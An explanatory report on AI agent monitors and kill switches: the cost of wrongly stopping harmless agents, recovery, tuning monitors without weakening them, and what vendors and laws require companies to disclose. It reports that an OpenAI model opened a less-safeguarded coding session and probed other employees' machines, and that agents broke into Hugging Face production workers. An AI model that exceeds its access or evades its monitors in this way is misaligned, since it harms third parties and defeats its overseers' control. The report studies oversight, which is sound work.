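Some actions cannot be undone. Vanlightly gives the example of an email that the wrong person has already read. The sender can only take a compensating action, a second action that offsets the first. A refund compensates for a mistaken charge, and a correction for a mistaken email. Neither fully restores the earlier situation, since the customer may have paid an overdraft fee, or the reader may have acted on the email.

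The retailer should decide on compensating actions before the agent starts. If the agent emails customers to say their accounts have moved, the retailer needs a second email ready in case the transfer is reversed. These compensating actions must also be safe to repeat, or restarting an interrupted repair could refund someone twice. If an agent's action can neither be undone nor adequately compensated for, a person should approve it first.

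Vanlightly also recommends methods that databases already use. A journal records each operation before the system carries it out, so whoever repairs the damage can see what the agent was about to do when it stopped. Versioned data keeps earlier copies of a record instead of overwriting them. The last resort is backups that the agent cannot change, stored separately from the system they protect. Google Cloud reported that its automation once deleted a customer's private cloud because staff had left a setting blank, but the customer's backups survived in a different storage service.

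### Restoring access and telling customers

When a system comes back, everything that was waiting for it may arrive at once. After an automated protection caused an outage at Railway, the company held back customers' deployments for about two hours so that the queued work would not overwhelm its systems. But the recovering systems sent so many requests to GitHub, the code-hosting site, that GitHub's automatic limits blocked them. This prevented some customers from logging in and prolonged the recovery.

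The same could happen to the retailer. If the agent resumed at double speed to make up for lost time, the monitor might wrongly flag the faster transfer as theft. The engineer should restore access in stages, perhaps starting with one batch, and tell the security team what activity to expect.

The people affected need to know what happened and whether they have to do anything. After its 2010 error, McAfee realised it had no fast way to contact its customers, many of whom could not have read a message on their broken computers. Google promises in its documentation to email the owners of a suspended project (Google Cloud), but this helps only if their email does not depend on the same account. The retailer should be able to reach customers without using either server.

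The message should also give the cause of the stop. Ayer did not know what had triggered SSLMate's suspensions, so he could not prevent the next one, and he decided he could not rely on Google for systems his customers used. If the retailer's security team tells the database team only that the agent is running again, the database team can't prevent another wrong stop either.

### Correcting the monitor without weakening it

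After a harmful wrong stop, it is natural to make the monitor less sensitive, but this also leads to more missed stops. After McAfee's error, for example, one expert advised customers who had not installed the corrected update to exclude svchost.exe from scanning. This would have prevented the crash, but malware often hides in that process, as Krebs on Security (2010) noted on the day of the error. The expert recommended the exclusion only until customers had the new update, but a busy administrator could easily have forgotten to remove it.

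Most of the pressure on a threshold is to loosen it, because people complain about wrong stops but often never learn of harmful sessions that were missed. Suppose a monitor misses 5 of every 100 harmful sessions, and each complaint leads to a change that lets through 2 more. After five of these seemingly small changes, it misses 15 in 100, a rate no one decided to accept.

A set of test cases makes the cost of a change visible. The retailer could keep the records of 40 harmful sessions and 160 harmless ones, including the 2 a.m. transfer, and run each proposed change against all of them. The figures here are invented:

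| Change to the monitor | Harmful sessions caught, out of 40 | Harmless sessions stopped, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 24 |
| Raise the threshold for every agent | 33 | 12 |
| Exempt the database agent | 30 | 15 |
| Check transfers against the recorded instruction | 38 | 14 |

Checking the instruction prevents ten wrong stops without missing any more of the harmful sessions, because it gives the monitor the information it lacked at 2 a.m. A higher threshold only makes the monitor act less often on the same information. The agent must not be able to edit the recorded instruction, or a hijacked agent could authorize its own actions.

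Forty harmful sessions are too few to reveal a small loss of sensitivity. The retailer should add new cases regularly and withhold some from the developers, so that they cannot tune the monitor just to pass the test.

Staff can also become less careful even if the threshold never changes, because each correct override adds to their alert fatigue. It is better to require a written reason for each override than to forbid overrides, since most of them may be correct. The reason should be one a reviewer can check, such as "matches the engineer's instruction of 6 p.m.", rather than "looks fine".

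Each month, a second person could then review 50 of these decisions without knowing what the first person decided. If none of the 50 is wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, so the reviews should continue. The retailer could also place a few recorded thefts among the real alerts and count how many of them staff dismiss. If staff dismiss three out of ten, the retailer should first reduce the number of alerts each person handles, because the monitor's threshold is not the main problem.

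## What developers and vendors publish about wrong interventions

Before buying a monitor, the retailer would want to know how often it has stopped harmless agents at other companies and how long those companies took to recover. The five companies compared below explain at length how they stop agents, but none fully answers either question.

### Six questions for five companies

The table covers OpenAI's three posts and technical report from July and August 2026, and what MuleSoft, ServiceNow, Okta and CrowdStrike have published about their kill switches. "Not found" means we found no answer in these documents, though the company may have the information or may have published it elsewhere.

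| Question | OpenAI | MuleSoft | ServiceNow | Okta | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often are stops wrong? | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| How long does it take to undo a wrong stop? | Not found | "In seconds", without measurements | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| How can someone contest a stop? | Users of the long-horizon model can let a paused session continue | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
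| Who may release a stopped agent? | Those users; undecided in August for research runs | Anyone with the required permissions | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Is there a worked case of a wrong stop? | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Is there compensation? | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Of the 30 answers, 26 are "not found", and most of the other four are incomplete. MuleSoft promises that customers can undo a false positive in seconds, but this means restoring the agent's access, not repairing its unfinished work. OpenAI lets users of its long-horizon model overrule a pause themselves, which is quicker than an appeal. For research runs, OpenAI had only promised, in August, to clarify who may approve a restart.

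Okta doesn't publish a rate of wrong stops, but its kill switch is manual, so that rate would mostly measure the judgement of its customers' administrators. A more important and surprising omission is in its support article, which lists three things to disable but doesn't explain how to turn them back on. An administrator who has just cut off a harmless agent would need to know whether to restore the authorization server before the agent's record, and whether the agent needs new credentials.

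CrowdStrike's kill switch went on sale only in November, so there may be few wrong stops to report. But the company should explain how to reverse a wrong stop, because a single action can affect many agents. CrowdStrike's *AI Security and Safety*, a product page, describes a switch that cuts off chosen AI models and providers at a gateway, and lists blocking by type of agent as "coming soon". If the retailer cut off the provider behind a faulty database agent, it would also stop any of the thirty customer-service agents that relied on the same provider and gateway.

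### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI has published far more than the vendors about its own failures, but almost all of it concerns agents that it should have stopped sooner. After testing the new monitor for its long-horizon model, OpenAI described three of the actions the monitor missed. In one, the model unnecessarily launched a second coding session with fewer safeguards. In another, it connected for no good reason to other machines assigned to its user, and tried unsuccessfully to connect to machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI gives no such description of a harmless session that the monitor paused.

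OpenAI claims that it has since tuned its deliberately conservative first version to interrupt less "without weakening the safeguards", but it gives no figures for interruptions or for harmful sessions caught. Fewer interruptions could mean that the monitor has become better at recognising harmless work or that it has become less sensitive. To tell which, readers would also need the share of harmful sessions it caught before and after the change, measured on the same cases.

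The August documents also report more about correct flags than about mistaken ones. According to the technical report, the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run the company tested. The report doesn't say how many harmless actions it would have flagged. OpenAI also improved its monitor's recall, the share of bad behaviour it catches, but readers need to know its precision too, the share of its flags that are correct.

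OpenAI found that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process users' datasets. It also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test behind the attack, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. False alarms are harder to count than these figures because someone has to judge each one, but OpenAI's 30-minute rule already requires staff to do this for the most serious alerts. The company could therefore publish how many such alerts it had, how many of them staff showed to be false in time, and how many pauses later turned out to be unnecessary. On 18 August, OpenAI promised a further post about the monitoring system, which would be a good place for these numbers.

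### What customers can measure for themselves

A customer can calculate some error rates that the vendors don't publish. In MuleSoft's product, the person reviewing a flagged agent either quarantines it or clears the flags. Suppose a customer reviews 60 flagged agents, clears 45 and quarantines 15. If the reviewers were right, three-quarters of the flagged agents were doing nothing wrong.

The number of wrong stops is harder to determine. If the retailer later restores nine of the 15 agents, some may have been harmless all along and others may have been faulty but since repaired. The administrator clicks "Restore Model Access" in both cases. MuleSoft's log records who acted, when and on which agent, but the documentation doesn't mention that it records why. The retailer should record the reason itself. It should also regularly copy the list of flagged and reviewed agents, which goes back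 only 90 days.

Counting alerts instead of agents would be misleading. By default, MuleSoft's software waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent, kind of anomaly and verdict. If it misjudges the same agent in the same way every five minutes all night, the retailer gets about one alert an hour.

ServiceNow's default setting sends warnings and leaves the trigger on, so it is well suited to measuring wrong stops before they do harm. The retailer could use this setting for three months and investigate every third-day warning. If eight of ten warnings concern triggers that were working as intended, automatic enforcement would have disabled eight useful triggers and two faulty ones. According to ServiceNow, each warning email includes the agent, the trigger, the number of affected records and a link to the settings, so the person who created the trigger can usually check it quickly.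 ServiceNow could ask willing customers for these counts and publish the total.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives a wider view of what companies document about stopping agents. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each was publicly available, could carry out general tasks with little supervision, and either attracted wide interest or came from a large or prominent developer. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public documents, websites and demonstrations, but did not test whether any control worked.

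Each researcher covered the same subjects for every agent, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23 percent responded in any form, and four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. The Index uses "none found" where public information is missing and "none" where the researchers confirmed that something doesn't exist.

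The Index's finding on stop controls therefore concerns documentation. The four autonomous agents without a documented way to stop them were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The count describes the end of 2025, before CrowdStrike launched its kill switch, so more products probably document a stop control now.

Staufer and colleagues say the Index's entries on control cover autonomy levels, approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops. Their list doesn't include mistaken stops. But the monitoring entries are relevant, because an owner needs a record of what the agent was doing to prove that a stop was wrong. Only 10 of the 30 agents provided detailed records of their actions. For many business agents, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

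The shortage of information about wrong stops is also part of a wider shortage of information about safety. The Index has eight safety entries for each agent, or 240 in total, and the researchers found nothing public for 135 of them. The share of entries with no public information was highest for business agents, at 66 percent, and lowest for chat agents, at 44 percent. A company that publishes no safety tests is unlikely to publish its stop button's errors. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information for all eight entries, so Anthropic may well disclose more about wrong stops than the five companies in the first table.

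### Error figures for filters and account bans

In early 2025, Anthropic researchers tested a filter meant to block help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. They reported that it raised the refusal rate on ordinary customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a useful measure of how much the filter affects harmless users. Anthropic published this figure alongside evidence of how well the filter resisted attacks.

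But an error rate for a chatbot's filter can't simply be applied to a long-running agent. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses one model request in 1,000, and the retailer's agent makes 500 requests during a night. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

A person chatting would rarely notice the filter, but it would interrupt about two in five overnight runs if the agent stopped at its first refusal. A vendor should therefore state whether its error rate is a share of requests, sessions or stops.

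Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans, how many of the account holders appeal and how many appeals succeed. These are the closest public figures to a count of wrong stops, but a ban is a judgement about a customer, usually for breaking the rules of use, whereas stopping an agent is usually a judgement about one task. A ban lasts until the customer wins an appeal. Banned customers notice the ban and have a reason to complain, but the owner of a stopped agent may be asleep and not notice the stop. A successful appeal restores the account, which may be all the customer needs, but if the ban also halted a database transfer, the customer still has to repair the data.

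The number of successful appeals is also a poor estimate of how many bans were wrong. Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts, 4,000 people appeal and 400 succeed. The company could truthfully report that it reversed 10 percent of appealed bans or 0.4 percent of all bans. Neither figure includes people who were wrongly banned but opened an account elsewhere instead of appealing. If independent reviewers examined 1,000 randomly chosen bans and found 30 mistakes, the best estimate would be that 3 percent of all bans, or about 3,000, were wrong. Random review is even more important for agents, because few people would appeal a ten-minute stop.

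### Why companies publish so little

None of the five companies explains why it omits these figures. One possible reason is that they can make even a good monitor look bad, as in the earlier example, where 91 percent of stops were wrong. A vendor that published such a figure would lose sales to a competitor that published nothing, even if the competitor's monitor was worse.

Liability is another likely reason companies withhold this information. A customer who lost money because of a wrong stop could use the company's published account of it in court, and Delta's claim against CrowdStrike shows how large such a loss can be. Liability is a better reason to withhold the details of a disputed case than a total, because a total doesn't prove that any particular stop was wrong.

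Security also limits how much detail vendors can safely publish. If a vendor explained exactly which legitimate transfers its monitor wrongly flags as theft, attackers could work out what the monitor allows and keep their own transfers just within those limits. But attackers would learn little from the number of wrong stops in a year.

Vendors may also have little data to publish. If a customer's administrator orders every stop, the vendor might not learn that a stop happened, let alone whether it was justified. This explanation is convincing for Okta, but not for OpenAI, which runs both the agents and the monitors and employs the people who review the alerts.

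OpenAI disclosed its staff's decision in June to let the evaluation continue, so embarrassment alone doesn't explain its omission either. It probably disclosed that decision because the July attack damaged another company, which announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI then had to explain why it hadn't stopped them. If its staff wrongly paused a training run for a day, that would mostly hurt OpenAI, and nobody outside the company would know to ask about it.

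### Whether the law requires a report

Laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to report dangerous behaviour by AI systems. California's SB 53 covers events such as a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. These categories do not include a monitor halting a harmless agent.

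The EU's AI Act could cover slightly more wrong interventions. It defines a serious incident partly by its effects, which include death, serious damage to property and a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The result might qualify if an AI monitor wrongly halted an agent that helped run a power grid, but the retailer's night of divided records would not. These reports also go to the authorities, so other customers might never see them.

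The Next Web reports that Europe's reporting duties may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Developers may therefore not have to report a failure to stop such a model from breaking into another company, and they can certainly leave a wrongly paused experiment unreported.

General rules on reporting outages may incidentally cover some wrong stops. EU cybersecurity law requires cloud providers, among others, to report incidents that severely disrupt their services, whatever the cause. A provider that suspended thousands of harmless agents might therefore have to file a report. That report would cover only the one outage, so the authority would not learn how often the provider makes smaller mistakes.

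CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, compared the company's kill switch to the airbags in a car, according to Cybernews. US law treats an airbag that inflates without a crash as a safety defect because it can injure the driver or cause an accident. The manufacturer must report and correct the defect, and manufacturers have recalled cars for it. A company whose kill switch stops harmless agents has no comparable general duty.

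### The Digital Services Act

The EU already requires online platforms to publish the kind of information that is missing for agents. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes posts or suspends accounts must report on its moderation at least once a year. If the platform uses automated moderation, the report must include indicators of the automated system's accuracy and possible error rate. It must also include how many complaints the platform received, the median time it took to decide on them, and how many decisions it reversed. Very small companies are exempt.

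The act also gives the affected user ways to get a mistake corrected. The platform has to give reasons for its decision and accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. It can't decide those complaints by software alone. A user who still disagrees can take the dispute to a certified outside body, although that body's decision isn't binding.

These rules cover moderation of users' posts, so they don't apply when a company stops an AI agent because of what the agent is doing. They do show that companies can publish error rates without making their systems useless, since platforms that publish them still use automated moderation and can withhold the detailed rules that spammers would exploit.

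The act doesn't prescribe how to calculate the error rate, so two platforms can report figures that aren't comparable. One might count successful complaints and another might review a random sample of decisions, and in the account-ban example the results of these methods differed more than sevenfold. A rule for agents should require random review. The complaint procedure would also have to be much faster, because restoring a wrongly deleted post can often wait a week, but a complaint about an agent stopped in the middle of a database transfer needs an answer within minutes.

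### A minimum public account

A useful account of wrong stops could fit on one page. The invented example below covers three months at a vendor that monitors agents for many companies.

| What to publish | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Number and kind of sessions monitored | 400,000 sessions of business agents |
| Stops, and who ordered them | 520 by the monitor, 14 by people |
| Results of reviewing the monitor's stops | 431 wrong, 62 right, 27 undecided |
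| Harmful test sessions caught | 171 of 200 |
| Time until release after a wrong stop | Median 14 minutes, longest 9 hours |
| Time until the customer had repaired the work | Median 50 minutes, longest 3 days |
| How to contest a stop, and who decides | A phone line open day and night; a reviewer who did not order the stop |
| Compensation | A refund of fees, plus repair costs up to a stated limit |
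| Changes to the monitor | A new version on 12 August |

From these figures, a buyer could calculate that 83 to 88 percent of the monitor's stops were wrong, depending on how the undecided cases are resolved, and that the monitor wrongly stopped only about one session in 900. Buyers need both numbers, because the first alone would make a good monitor look useless and the second alone would not show how much work the wrong stops create.

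The results on harmful test sessions are just as important, because without them a vendor could report no wrong stops by selling a monitor that never stopped anything. The date of the new version matters because a three-month average could combine a poor monitor in July with a good one in September. If there were enough stops, the vendor should report the two versions separately.

A vendor that publishes both recovery times can't present restored access as a full recovery. It would have to ask its customers for the repair time, and some wouldn't answer, so it should also publish how many did.

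A company that judges its own stops has a reason to classify doubtful ones as correct. It could reduce this bias by giving an outside reviewer a random sample of stops and publishing how often the reviewer disagreed with it. The reviewer would need to see the owner's instructions as well as the monitor's alert.

For a small company, publishing a percentage could be worse than publishing no figure. If the company stopped three agents in a year and one stop was wrong, its long-run error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 91 percent. The company should describe each of the three stops instead.

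Larger vendors should also include at least one worked case, once they have fixed the fault. The retailer's could read: "At 2 a.m. on Saturday, our monitor halted a transfer of customer records that an engineer had ordered, because it didn't have access to her instruction. A colleague confirmed the mistake at 2:30 and released the agent at 2:40. The transfer finished at 7:30 instead of 6:00. The monitor now checks each transfer against the recorded instruction." An attacker would gain little from this, as long as agents can't change the recorded instructions. Another company could use it to check whether its own monitor has the same fault.
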